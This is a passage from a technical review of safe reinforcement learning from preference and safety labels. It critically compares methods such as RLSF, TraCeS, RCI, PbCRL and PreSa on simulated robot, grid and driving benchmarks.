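Varying the weights helps to separate return from cost, even though each label records only a winner. In the earlier example, trajectory 2 has a return 10 higher than trajectory 3 and a cost 16 higher. With a weight of v on negative cost and 1 − v on return, trajectory 2 wins when v is below 10/26, or about 0.385. If the labels show that it wins at v = 0.35 and loses at v = 0.45, the return gap must be between 0.54 and 0.82 times the cost gap (the true ratio is 0.625). The labels still don't determine the size of either gap.

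The reward model therefore estimates a separate reward for each objective at each step. To predict a label, it combines these estimates using the weights stored with that label and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy also takes the weights as input. Mu and colleagues train it with envelope Q-learning (EQL), an existing multi-objective algorithm, and recompute the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. After training, a user can request more cautious behavior, for example in bad weather, by changing the weights instead of retraining the policy.

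A program can easily judge the same pair once with 35% of the weight on cost and once with 45%, but few people could apply either weight consistently, and they would first need to know the units. Mu and colleagues assume a teacher who can answer under any weights, and leave relaxing that assumption to future work.

They tested the method on five tasks with five random seeds each. Their only baseline is EQL trained on the true rewards, which they call the oracle. They measured expected utility and hypervolume. Expected utility is the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. Hypervolume is the size of the region of possible returns that the learned policies cover, measured from a worst-case point. They report the results as training curves, without a table of scores.

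| Task | Objectives | Segment length | Agent trained on labels, against EQL on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (a submarine on a grid) | treasure, time | 7 | similar utility |
| Fruit Tree (a path through a binary tree) | six nutrients | 6 | equal utility, higher hypervolume |
| Resource Gathering (a grid with two enemies) | survival, gold, a gem | 10 | near-optimal utility, weaker hypervolume |
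| Energy storage | electricity bill, battery wear | 10 | higher utility, equal hypervolume |
| Three-lane highway | speed, keeping right, collisions | 3 and 6 | higher on both |

An agent trained on labels can beat one trained on the reward that produced them, even though a scripted teacher knows nothing beyond the true reward. The teacher can't give extra credit for useful intermediate steps, as people may have done for Christiano and colleagues, so the gain must come from easier training. Mu and colleagues suggest that EQL learned to favour speed early in the highway task, drove aggressively, and had to start exploring again once collisions mattered, while comparisons led the other agent towards sensible trade-offs. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The result shows that EQL did better with the learned reward on this task, but a stronger algorithm might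 have done even better with the true one.

The highway scores are also a poor guide to safety. A crash subtracts 1 point and driving at full speed adds 1 point per step, so at equal weights one fast step offsets a crash, unless the crash also ends the episode. About a fifth of uniformly drawn sets of three weights put less than 0.1 on collisions. Expected utility averages over all the draws, and neither measure gives the number of crashes. In Resource Gathering, where meeting an enemy carries a 10% risk of death, Mu and colleagues attribute the weaker hypervolume to a reward model that was imprecise about rare outcomes, and a cost model most needs to be accurate about outcomes that are rare and serious.

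Their theory doesn't fully cover these experiments either. They prove that labels under enough different weights recover every policy on a convex Pareto front, provided the segments are long enough to rank in the same order as the whole trajectories they came from. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step, and segment scores at least 1 apart, their formula requires segments of about 527 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. The formula gives a worst-case bound for tasks that never end. Six steps cover a whole Fruit Tree episode, but ten steps cover only a fifth of an energy storage episode.

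### Letting the judge decline to choose

Drago and colleagues don't give the judge any weights, and the judge may also call two trajectories equal or incomparable. The model has to infer several rewards from the answers alone. In the experiment, a program draws the answers from the same formula that the model fits.

The agent starts at the bottom left of a 5 × 5 grid and moves for 20 steps. The first objective gives a reward of 1 for each step in the bottom-right corner and −0.1 for any other step. The second deducts 0.1 per step for every row the agent is below the top. A trajectory that goes straight to the corner and stays there scores 18.7 points higher on the first objective and 7.4 points lower on the second than one that goes straight to the top row and stays there. Under Drago and colleagues' settings, the simulated judge labels this pair incomparable 97% of the time. A version with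 three objectives adds two obstacles and deducts 0.5 for each step next to an obstacle.

In each of ten runs, an exploring policy that ignored the rewards produced 2,000 trajectories. The program drew 5,000 random pairs from them and labelled each pair once. It fitted the model to 3,200 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing and for deciding when to stop training.

With two objectives, the model recovered the corner reward almost exactly, and the top-row reward had the right pattern apart from a constant. With three objectives, the model wrongly attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two rewards, and the top-row estimate included a spurious bonus at the corner. Drago and colleagues present these results as heat maps of the grid averaged over the runs, but give no error figure.

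More data wouldn't fix the leak, because the formula depends only on the sum of the gaps and how widely they are spread. For three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards give the same sum and spread for every pair. In one of them, the component in the obstacle's place is 2/3 of the corner reward plus 2/3 of the top-row reward minus 1/3 of the obstacle reward, and the other two components follow the same pattern. These components fit every answer as well as the true rewards do. If an engineer mistakes this component for the obstacle reward and raises its weight to 2/3, with 1/6 on each of the others, the obstacle terms cancel out and the agent trains only on the corner and top-row rewards.

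An engineer who inspected the component would probably notice that it favours cells next to obstacles. Drago and colleagues could put their learned components in the right order because they had the true rewards to compare them with, which are not available with human judges. The answers do determine the total, so an agent trained on the equally weighted sum still pursues the right goal.

The formula gives every objective equal weight, so the experiment doesn't estimate weights. If a judge cared twice as much about obstacles, the model would represent this as obstacle rewards that were twice as large. The program also fixed the model's sensitivity to conflict at its true value and identified each cell of the grid exactly. With people, both would be uncertain, so the clean result for two objectives is close to a best case.

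### One reward model for each teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels of different teachers separate. Each teacher has its own fixed weights over the objectives. In a running-robot task, for example, one teacher prefers speed and the other prefers a slow gait that saves energy. Each teacher's labels train a separate reward model, and the models share no parameters. A second set of weights then balances the teachers against each other. The program trains six policies, each with different weights on the teachers, and the user chooses among them.

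The experiments would match the design with two separate labels if one teacher ranked on return and another on cost. They come close to that, but they contain no hazards and set no limit on any objective. The objectives, across four simulated tasks, are speed, energy, fuel, stable landing, task progress and effort.

As in the experiments of Mu and colleagues, the program varies the weights used to produce the labels, but Adikari and colleagues keep them close to each teacher's own weights. They also tested LEMUR with ordinary reward models that don't take weights as input, and it still learned good compromises. This version is more realistic for human judges.

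Agents trained on a single model of all the labels, or on the average of the separately learned rewards, made little progress. The comparison partly favours LEMUR by design, because Adikari and colleagues score a method on its best policy for each teacher, and a method with only one policy is scored on that policy for every teacher. Even with perfect reward models, a single policy can't be both the fastest and the most economical. A set of specialists, one for each teacher, would score well even if none was a usable compromise, but a robot that must be both fast and safe needs a single policy that manages both.

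The comparison with the method of Mu and colleagues is fairer, because both methods had six policies. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on one of the four tasks, a hopping robot, at 3.67 million against 2.27 million. On the other three, the difference was within the spread between seeds, and LEMUR's average was slightly lower on two of them. Adikari and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that a model fitted to pooled labels has to average over conflicting teachers. This is puzzling if the pooled model receives the weights behind each label, as the method normally requires. Two teachers who weigh the same speed and energy differently don't contradict each other once the model has their weights, and pooling should then help, because it provides more labels for the same rewards. The advantage on the hopping robot may therefore have another cause.

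The quality of the learned rewards also varied by task. Adikari and colleagues compared how the learned and true rewards ranked individual states. The correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, was 0.95 for the hopping robot, 0.71 for the running one, and 0.52 for a robot arm closing a drawer. On the running robot, 260 labels per teacher were enough to train adequate policies, compared with the 3,900 used in the main experiments, and performance stayed reasonable with up to 15% of labels reversed.

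### Changing the weight on cost

None of these three experiments varies the weight on a safety cost while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) does, but it uses known rewards and costs and no preference labels, so its results concern what happens to a weight once a reward and a cost exist.

The experiments use GRPO, a common training method for language models. The program runs a group of eight episodes from the same starting point and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in the better episodes more likely. When there is both a reward and a cost, the program can combine them before standardising, or standardise each separately and then combine them.

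Girgis and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid in which a fifth of the cells are lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a cost of 1 for each step onto lava. They tried nine fixed weights on this cost, from 0 to 1. When the program combined reward and cost before standardising them, the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum, and larger weights could hardly reduce them further. When it standardised them separately, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

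The reason is a rescaling that they derive. If the program combines first, the weight that actually acts on the standardised cost is

w × σ_C / σ_S,

where σ_C is the standard deviation of cost within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. Suppose all eight episodes reach the goal, four without touching lava and four after two steps in it. At w = 0.01 the scores are 1 and 0.98, and at w = 1 they are 1 and −1. After standardising, they are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the weight has disappeared. With separate standardising, the lava part of the signal is ±0.01 at the lower weight and ±1 at the higher one.

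Girgis and colleagues argue that gradual control better reflects what the weights are meant to do. This is debatable. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal however late it arrives, so without discounting, a detour around the lava doesn't reduce its return, and even at a weight of 0.01 the best policy takes the detour. By that standard, the near-minimal lava visits were correct. Combining first fell short on reaching the goal, which still matters at that weight because missing it in one more episode out of a hundred lowers the average return as much as an extra lava step in every episode.

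A driving experiment in the same study shows the opposite failure. Girgis and colleagues trained a model that plans a car's path from images and text, and combined three safety measures with a score for progress and comfort. They first weighted all four equally at 0.25, then raised the weight on staying in the drivable area to 0.8. The table gives the share of real test scenes in which the car stayed in that area.

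| Weight on keeping to the drivable area | Combined, then standardised | Standardised, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| 0.8 | 64.3% | 76.5% |

More than tripling the weight had almost no effect when the program combined the terms before standardising. The same formula could explain this, because if every path in a group stays on the road, only the other terms differ, and standardising enlarges those differences to full size however small their weights are. All four versions did worse than the model's 78.9% before this training. With a constraint in place of the fixed weight, the figure was 88.7% when the program combined first and 92.8% when it standardised first.

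### When a weight changes a label

Preference labels can fail to reflect a weight in much the same way. Under weighted ranking, if two trajectories have the same return, an oracle prefers the one with the lower cost at any positive weight. In the lava grid, if 90% of episodes reach the goal, two randomly chosen trajectories have the same return 82% of the time, and a weight of 0.01 gives those pairs the same labels as a weight of 1. In the other 18% of pairs, one trajectory reaches the goal and the other doesn't, and the weight can change the label only if the successful trajectory spent more steps in lava.

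When a teacher samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, its error rate depends on the size of the weight on cost. If two trajectories both reach the goal and one spends two more steps in lava, the teacher prefers the safer one with probability 0.505 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.88 at a weight of 1. How strongly a learned reward responds to the weight therefore depends on the weight itself, how often returns tie, and how the teacher makes mistakes. A researcher could measure this response by relabelling the same pairs under several weights and counting the lava steps of the agents trained on each set.

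## Simulation experiments that learn a cost model from safety labels

In many tasks the reward is easy to define, such as the time a car takes to reach its destination, but nobody can list everything that counts as unsafe. The studies in this section therefore take the reward as given and learn only the cost. A program labels trajectories using the simulator's true cost, a model learns a cost for each step from those labels, and the agent trains to keep the learned cost within a limit. The researchers then measure the trained agent's true cost. The agent breaks the true limit if the model underestimates cost, and gives up return unnecessarily if the model overestimates it.

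### One label for many steps

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). The agent runs a batch of trajectories, an evaluator labels some of them, the program refits the cost model, and the agent trains on the new costs before running the next batch. Each step costs either 0 or 1, and the designer knows the threshold. The program cuts a trajectory into segments of k steps, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. This is stricter than the safety label ε, which allows any cost up to d. RLSF uses the threshold only when training the agent.

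The most direct way to fit these labels, multiplying per-step safety probabilities, breaks down for long segments. If p_t is the estimated probability that step t is safe, the whole segment is safe with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, and training adjusts the estimates to make these products match the labels. An untrained network that gives every step a probability of 0.5 puts the chance that a 500-step trajectory is safe at about 10⁻¹⁵⁰. An "unsafe" label then matches the prediction almost perfectly and provides almost no training signal, while a "safe" label produces an enormous loss. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

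RLSF instead copies a segment's label onto every step in the segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. Steps in hazards are always labeled "unsafe". A harmless step gets whatever label its segment received, so the same harmless situation is labeled "safe" in some segments and "unsafe" in others. The best classifier estimates the probability that a step is safe as the share of "safe" labels given to that situation, and RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when this estimate is below one half.

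Longer segments inflate the cost because a harmless step is more likely to share its segment with a harmful one. Suppose 1% of steps are in hazards, scattered independently. In segments of 10 steps, a harmless step has a 9% chance of being labelled "unsafe". At 70 steps the chance passes one half, and the model assigns a cost of 1 to everything the agent does. If the same number of hazardous steps came in bursts of ten, this would happen at about 700 steps. The maximum usable segment length therefore depends on the agent's behaviour, which is usually bad early in training. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps in the driving tasks because an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled "unsafe".

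If the labels are correct and the data cover every state and action, any error in the learned cost is provably an overestimate, because no hazard step appears in a safe segment. Any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost. The guarantee is weaker in practice because a real network has to extrapolate to situations missing from its data.

Overestimates can also persist, because the agent avoids a region that the model wrongly assigns a cost and never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. Underestimates don't persist in this way, since the agent enters the region and the evaluator marks the result as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues suggest this loop as one reason why agents became too cautious when the program kept only the last 100,000 steps of feedback. They also tried raising the threshold to compensate for the inflated cost,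 which improved performance on a circle task with a simulated car. However, the safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody can measure without the true cost.

### What RLSF achieved, and with how many labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks, with six seeds each, and compared it with the best run of agents trained on the true cost. In seven of the tasks, the cost limit was zero and each label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. RLSF did well when the unsafe condition was simple, such as moving too fast. On the Walker2d velocity task, it reached a return of 2,783, compared with 2,947 for training on true costs, and only 0.05% of its steps incurred a cost. On the circle task with the Point robot, it reached a return of 36.4, compared with 45.3, and 1.9% of its steps incurred a cost.

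The other four tasks were Goal and Push, each with two robots, and every label covered a single step. On Goal, the Point robot earned a return of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, within the limit of 40 and close to the best run with true costs, which earned 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. But a label for a single step is that step's true cost, so the experiment doesn't test whether RLSF can find the harmful step in a segment. The evaluator labeled about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million steps, which would take a person roughly 2,200 hours at one second per label. With longer segments on the same task, the learned cost rose far above the true cost and performance dropped sharply. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to the small obstacles, which the robot touches only briefly.

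The learned cost transferred between robots. A cost model was trained with the Point robot, using only the inputs that describe the surroundings, and then used unchanged to train Doggo, a four-legged robot. On Goal, Doggo reached a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with a return of 1.45 and a cost of 40.9 when it trained on the true cost.

To save labels, RLSF requests a label for a trajectory only if it contains enough new states. It multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result, so similar states usually get the same code. A state counts as new if its code has never appeared in a labelled trajectory. (The printed algorithm has this test the wrong way round.) The number of requests falls as the agent's behaviour settles down. With about 2,000 labelled trajectories per method, this rule gave better results than choosing trajectories at random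 or by the classifier's uncertainty. However, the rule ignores that uncertainty, so a robot could pass the edge of a hazard many times without triggering another request, even if the classifier still can't locate the edge.

### A cost that depends on what came before

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, don't assume that the designer knows the cost threshold. Their method, TraCeS, gets a single label showing whether the total cost of a trajectory, or part of one, is within that threshold, and has to infer how much each step contributed.

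A simpler model, built for comparison, estimates a cost for each step and a single budget b̂. It gives the probability that a trajectory is safe as σ(b̂ − Σĉ_t), where ĉ_t is the estimated cost of step t. The paper's objection is that adding the same constant to the budget and to the total cost leaves this probability unchanged. Without discounting, however, such a shift also leaves the constraint unchanged, so it should do no harm. The simpler model still performed badly. Its average true cost exceeded the budget in seven of twelve tasks, and in the Hopper velocity task it was 284 against a budget of 25.

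TraCeS estimates the probability P_t that the first t steps are within the budget, and gives step t the score P_t / P_(t−1). The product of the scores is the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is within the budget. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in one step, that step scores 0.5. In training, the agent's cost for each step is the negative logarithm of the step's score, which is 0.69 for this step and 0 for a step that leaves the estimate unchanged.

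A recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) summarises the trajectory so far, and the policy receives this summary as an extra input. The learned cost of the same hazard can therefore be low at the start of an episode and high once the budget is nearly used up, which isn't possible when the cost is computed from the current state alone. Low and Kumar found that most of the learned cost fell on the few steps just after the true total cost passed 25, with smaller spikes at other hazard steps. This learned cost fits the labels well but differs from the simulator's, which counts every hazard step equally.

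TraCeS also differs from a CMDP in its constraint, which requires at least 90% of trajectories to be within the budget instead of limiting the average cost. To turn this into a sum over steps, Low and Kumar require the average logarithm of a trajectory's safety probability to be at least log 0.9, or −0.105. This is stricter than the 90% requirement. If the model gives a trajectory a 1% probability of being safe, the logarithm is −4.6, so only about one trajectory in 44 can have a probability that low, rather than one in ten, even if all the others have a probability of 1. Low and Kumar then discount the terms in the sum, which loosens the condition for violations late in an episode.

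Low and Kumar pre-trained the models on labelled DSRL data to about 95% accuracy and kept retraining them as the agent learned. With eight seeds per task, TraCeS stayed within the budget of 25 on average in all twelve tasks, while agents trained on the true cost exceeded it in five. An agent that aims for an average cost of exactly 25 will often slightly exceed it, while one that has to keep nearly every trajectory under 25 will have a lower average cost and usually a lower return. On the ant velocity task, for example, TraCeS had a return of 2,885, compared with 3,313 for the agent trained on the true cost. The results therefore don't mean that labels are more informative than the true cost.

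The comparison with RLSF covers eight of the tasks. TraCeS had the higher return on six and needed fewer labels on six. However, RLSF's caution did not always come with a lower return. On Walker2d, RLSF had a return of 2,798 and a cost of 0.3, while TraCeS had a return of 2,211 and a cost of 24.1. RLSF used 15,227 labelled trajectories on that task, and TraCeS used 5,735.

TraCeS also selects which trajectories to label, based on the model's uncertainty about each trajectory's summed log scores relative to the size of that sum. Because the measure is relative, a trajectory that looks almost certainly safe can still be selected, which helps catch underestimates. Labelling every trajectory instead gave similar results on most tasks.

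### Spreading a stop signal backwards

A safety monitor often gives a different kind of label by stopping the machine at the first unsafe moment, which ends the record. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studied how to learn from a fixed dataset of such records. Each stopped trajectory has a cost of 1 at its last step and 0 at every other step.

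This label already identifies the first unsafe step, which RLSF and TraCeS have to infer, but it provides no warning beforehand. The agent learns a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current situation, and a single 1 at the end of a long record is a poor training signal for it. The method, RCI, therefore moves part of the cost to earlier steps.

A sequence model reads the trajectory and predicts after every step whether the monitor will stop it. The new cost of a step is the change in the prediction, and the last step also receives whatever is missing from the true total. Suppose a stopped trajectory has four steps and the predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The changes are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and the last step gets another 0.2 to make up the total:

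0.1 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.

The total is right even if the predictions are poor. Gelo and colleagues conclude that every policy keeps the same expected cost, so the same policies satisfy the constraint and the best of them doesn't change. This is correct for undiscounted totals, but their constraint includes discounting, so moving cost to an earlier step increases the discounted total. The new cost of a step also depends on everything before it, while the cost critic takes only the current state and action as input. The critic therefore has to average over different histories, which the theorem doesn't cover.

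They tested RCI on a highway simulator and on a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard, using datasets of 5,000 episodes each. RCI reduced the rate of violations about fivefold, according to their summary. Agents trained on the raw stop labels, or on the output of a classifier for dangerous steps, had more violations. On the highway, RCI's return did not differ significantly from that of an agent that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but with five seeds such a test could easily miss a real loss. They also selected the policy with the fewest violations from each sweep of cost budgets, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do without trying the policies out.

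Learning was fairly robust to errors in the labels. Gelo and colleagues moved the stop points by up to 15 steps in either direction, and in a separate test reversed the labels of 20% of the trajectories. Violations rose less with RCI than with the other two methods.

A narrow safety label can miss other unsafe behavior. In the highway experiment, the monitor flagged the car only when it came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. Under the strictest budget, the trained car kept its distance from traffic and then left the highway. Gelo and colleagues add that the redistributed costs reflect statistical association, so a step can get a high cost because it tends to precede a stop, even if the action taken there did not cause the stop.

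### Comparisons and safety labels together

Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, combines comparisons, safety labels and a dead zone. They compared it with an agent trained on the true cost, with RLSF, and with the same Lagrangian algorithm using a standard Bradley–Terry cost model.

The pairs were built from random samples of trajectories generated by an agent that had trained with the true cost and the true threshold. Trajectories were compared by their true cumulative cost, and each was labeled safe or unsafe using the true threshold. Every method that learned from labels had 20,000 queries. PbCRL used 18,000 before the agent started training and 2,000 during training.

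The source of the trajectories probably made the problem easier. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to a limit of 20 is likely to produce many trajectories with costs near 20, and those show where the threshold lies. In a real application the cost is unknown, so no such agent would exist to produce the data.

The experiments cover six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the average true cost.

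| Task (limit) | True costs | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619; 4.82 | 2,367; 4.66 | 2,494; 5.58 | 2,084; 3.26 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057; 4.88 | 2,659; 4.62 | 2,807; 4.91 | 2,415; 3.66 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876; 5.03 | 5,247; 4.85 | 5,948; 5.89 | 4,816; 4.05 |
| Goal (20) | 23.50; 20.70 | 23.41; 18.50 | 24.26; 26.97 | 5.78; 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 4.77; 36.17 | 3.20; 34.86 | 4.09; 41.85 | 1.07; 20.05 |
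| Button (40) | 8.96; 38.25 | 8.73; 37.51 | 9.01; 50.78 | −2.01; 4.26 |

PbCRL is the only method that stayed within the cost limit on every task without losing most of the return on any of them. On Goal, its return was almost as high as that of the agent with true costs and its cost was slightly lower, while the standard model exceeded the limit by 35%.

But the standard model doesn't always underestimate cost. On Walker2d its cost was 4.91, within the limit of 5, and it earned more reward than PbCRL. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid it exceeded the limit by 0.58 and 0.89, but the spread between seeds was about 2 on each, so these results could be chance. It clearly failed on Goal, Push and Button, where cost comes from hitting or entering things. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that accidents cluster and produce a few trajectories with very high cost, but these navigation tasks also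 differ from the velocity tasks in many other ways.

The learned costs give more direct evidence. The learned limit is zero, and on Goal the standard agent's average learned cost was 0.12, so it had almost exactly met the constraint it was given while its true cost was 27. On Push the learned cost was 1.62, so the agent hadn't satisfied even its learned constraint, and the cost model can't be the only cause of the excess.

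PbCRL also loses some return that its constraint doesn't explain. On Push it earned a third less than the agent with true costs, although their costs differed by only 1.3. On the three velocity tasks it earned 10% to 13% less at nearly the same cost. If a slightly strict threshold were the only error, the lower return should come with a clearly lower cost, so the learned model is probably also assigning cost to the wrong steps.

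On Goal, RLSF's learned cost averaged 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. The limit was 20, so the agent could not satisfy the constraint under the learned cost and kept giving up return trying to. Li and colleagues attribute this to labelling long segments, and it is the result we would expect from the reduction to single steps. But Chirra and colleagues had used single-step labels on Goal and Push because they expected long segments to fail there. The comparison therefore shows that RLSF performs poorly with 20,000 coarse labels on these tasks, and does not show that it fails with the labels it was designed to use.

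Li and colleagues chose a different cost limit for each task. When every task had a limit of 20, returns on Push and Button fell sharply for every method, including the agent with true costs, and they consider such a test uninformative. The methods still differed in cost. On Push, PbCRL had an average cost of 20.7 and the standard model 28.2. On Walker2d, the standard model averaged 20.4, barely over the limit.

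### Testing the explanation

To check whether PbCRL works for the stated reason, Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. For two lists of equal length, this is the root mean square of the differences between entries after both lists are sorted and paired in order. If the true costs are 0, 8 and 100 and the estimates are 0, 8 and 40, the distance is about 35, all of it from the largest value, so the measure is sensitive to errors in the tail.

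| Task | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

In each task, the method with the smaller distance also had a true cost nearer the limit. Label accuracy predicted this much less well. On Button, the standard model predicted 82% of the labels correctly but led to a cost of 50.8, while PbCRL predicted 80% correctly and led to a cost of 37.5. This supports the theoretical point that a model can reproduce the labels and still get the average cost wrong.

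Learned costs have no natural unit, so they must be converted before they can be compared with steps in hazards, and the distances depend on the conversion. Li and colleagues mention normalising the costs for a plot but don't explain how they converted them for the distances.

Varying the width δ of the dead zone is a better test, because it changes one part of the method at a time.

| δ | Goal: return; cost | Goal: distance | Push: return; cost | Push: distance |
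|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55; 28.05 | 38.9 | 4.15; 42.50 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 24.79; 27.46 | 33.5 | 3.81; 40.26 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 23.41; 18.50 | 16.8 | 3.20; 34.86 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 22.51; 16.49 | 29.1 | 2.96; 30.91 | 23.6 |

The dead zone lowers the true cost, and without it the agent exceeds the limit on both tasks. A wider dead zone lowers the cost further but also reduces return somewhat, as expected of a safety margin. Li and colleagues prefer δ = 1 because it gives the smallest distance and a cost just under the limit. Both criteria depend on the true cost, which a user of the method wouldn't have. However, the same starting value worked on all six tasks.

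The paper describes adjusting δ during training by gradient descent, but a small change in δ doesn't directly change the predicted share of unsafe trajectories, so the printed formula has no useful gradient. The software must use some approximation.

If the dead zone acts as a margin, lowering the threshold might work as well. Li and colleagues trained the standard model on Goal with thresholds of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but they report a worse trade-off between return and cost than PbCRL's. They also argue that lowering the threshold isn't possible in practice, because human labels contain it only implicitly. But they didn't test an alternative that doesn't require knowing the true threshold. A researcher could require the learned cost to be below, say, −1 instead of 0, and tune that number with the same safety labels that PbCRL uses to adjust δ.

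Another term in PbCRL's loss rewards variance in the learned costs. Li and colleagues call it a signal-to-noise ratio and divide the variance by the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly the labels are split. The model can't change the labels, so the division only rescales the term. They reason that a policy learns slowly if every trajectory has nearly the same cost, and they prove that greater variance raises an upper bound on the policy's gradient, though a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

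The variance term did help in the experiment. On Goal, removing it lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7 and left the cost unchanged at about 18.4. Halfway through training, the cost was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it. With ten times the chosen weight, the return was only 6.5 and the cost was 21.9. The dead zone thus seems to account for most of the safety, and the variance term for some of the return.

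The 2,000 labels collected during training also matter. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on the 18,000 earlier labels and then left it fixed, the agent exceeded the cost limit on both tasks. On Goal, it reached a return of 24.79 at a cost of 22.70, against a limit of 20. On Push, it reached a return of 3.77 at a cost of 37.48, against a limit of 35. A changing policy visits situations that the earlier trajectories don't contain, so a fixed cost model has to extrapolate. Its costs were still lower than those of the standard Bradley–Terry model, which were 26.97 on Goal and 41.85 on Push.

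### Driving and noisy labels

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in a driving simulator with two highway tasks, passing a blocked road and changing lanes. The cost covers leaving the road, speeding and driving too close to other cars, and the limit is 0.1. PbCRL stayed within the limit on both tasks, with costs of 0.07 and 0.08. The standard model exceeded it, and RLSF was again too cautious. Li and colleagues also ran a small test on a language model, using human labels.

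The blocked-road task raises a doubt about the explanation. The distance between learned and true costs was nearly the same for PbCRL (5.9) and the standard model (6.0), yet only PbCRL kept to the limit, so the distance doesn't account for the difference between the two methods on this task.

All these results come from correct labels, an assumption that Li and colleagues name as a limitation. They also tested how the learned cost changes when some labels are wrong. On Goal, making 10% of the labels wrong raised PbCRL's distance from 16.8 to 36.8, and making 30% wrong raised it to 82.8, slightly worse than the standard model's 79.6. On the blocked road, the distance rose only from 5.9 to 9.4. Li and colleagues suggest that lanes and gaps between cars leave less room for error than an open floor.

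They report only distances for this test, not the true costs of agents trained on the noisy labels. In the dead-zone experiment on Goal, a distance of 38.9 corresponded to a cost of 28, so mislabeling 10% of the preferences might be enough to push PbCRL over the limit. The test also covers only wrong preferences, not wrong safety labels, the errors that raised cost in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

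## Offline experiments on fixed datasets

Li and colleagues found that their agent broke the cost limit unless the program kept collecting new labels as the agent's behaviour changed. Offline learning doesn't allow new labels to be collected this way, because every label describes behaviour logged earlier from other policies. Researchers use the simulator only after training, to measure the policy's true reward and cost.

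### Training a policy straight from the labels

PreSa, the method that Gong and colleagues designed, fits neither a reward model nor a cost model. It adjusts the policy until the policy's own choices agree with the labels. With the 10,000 pairs labelled as described earlier, training has five steps:

1. A reference policy, π_ref, learns to copy the actions in all the segments and stays fixed from then on.
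2. The program gives each segment the score S = Σ log[π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)], where π is the policy in training. The software sets log π(a|s) to minus the squared distance between the action π would take and the recorded one. S is therefore positive when π comes closer to the recorded actions than π_ref does.
3. The preference loss for a pair is −log σ(0.2 × [S(winner) − S(loser)]). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with S in place of an estimated return, and it pulls the policy towards the winner's actions and away from the loser's.
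4. For the safety labels, the program multiplies S by a constant b, subtracts the average of bS over all segments, and puts the result through σ to get the probability that the segment is safe.
5. Training minimises the preference loss under a constraint: the average probability given to the correct safety label must be at least q. A multiplier ν ≥ 0 enforces this. The program adds ν × (q − average probability) to the loss and raises ν while the average is below q.

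In the Bullet tasks, b is 1 and q is 0.95. If the average score is zero, a safe 64-step segment reaches a probability of 0.95 at a score of 2.94. At every step, π then has to be closer to the recorded action than π_ref is, by about 0.046 in squared distance. For an unsafe segment, it has to be further away by the same amount.

This constraint contains no cost total, and the threshold d affects it only through the labels. Gong and colleagues prove that the average probability on the dataset is close to the average on new segments from the same source. For 20,000 independent segments, the sampling part of the gap is at most about 0.01 with 95% confidence, and a further term depends on how flexible the policy network is. The bound doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that satisfies the constraint on the dataset will remain safe when deployed, because it covers how well the policy's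 action probabilities sort logged segments, while a deployed policy's cost depends on the states its own actions lead to.

### Results against learned reward and cost models

Gong and colleagues tested every method at three thresholds per task with three random seeds. Their main baseline, adapted from Safe RLHF, fits a reward model and a cost model to the labels, then trains a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a sequence model that picks actions to match a requested return and cost. Each cell gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost.

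| Suite | Tasks | PreSa | Adapted Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 10 selected | 0.22; 0.78 | 0.24; 1.50 |
| | all 21 | 0.25; 1.23 | 0.32; 1.70 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 4 selected | 0.28; 0.29 | 0.53; 1.71 |
| | all 8 | 0.41; 0.81 | 0.59; 1.49 |
| MetaDrive | 3 selected | 0.27; 0.44 | 0.39; 1.28 |
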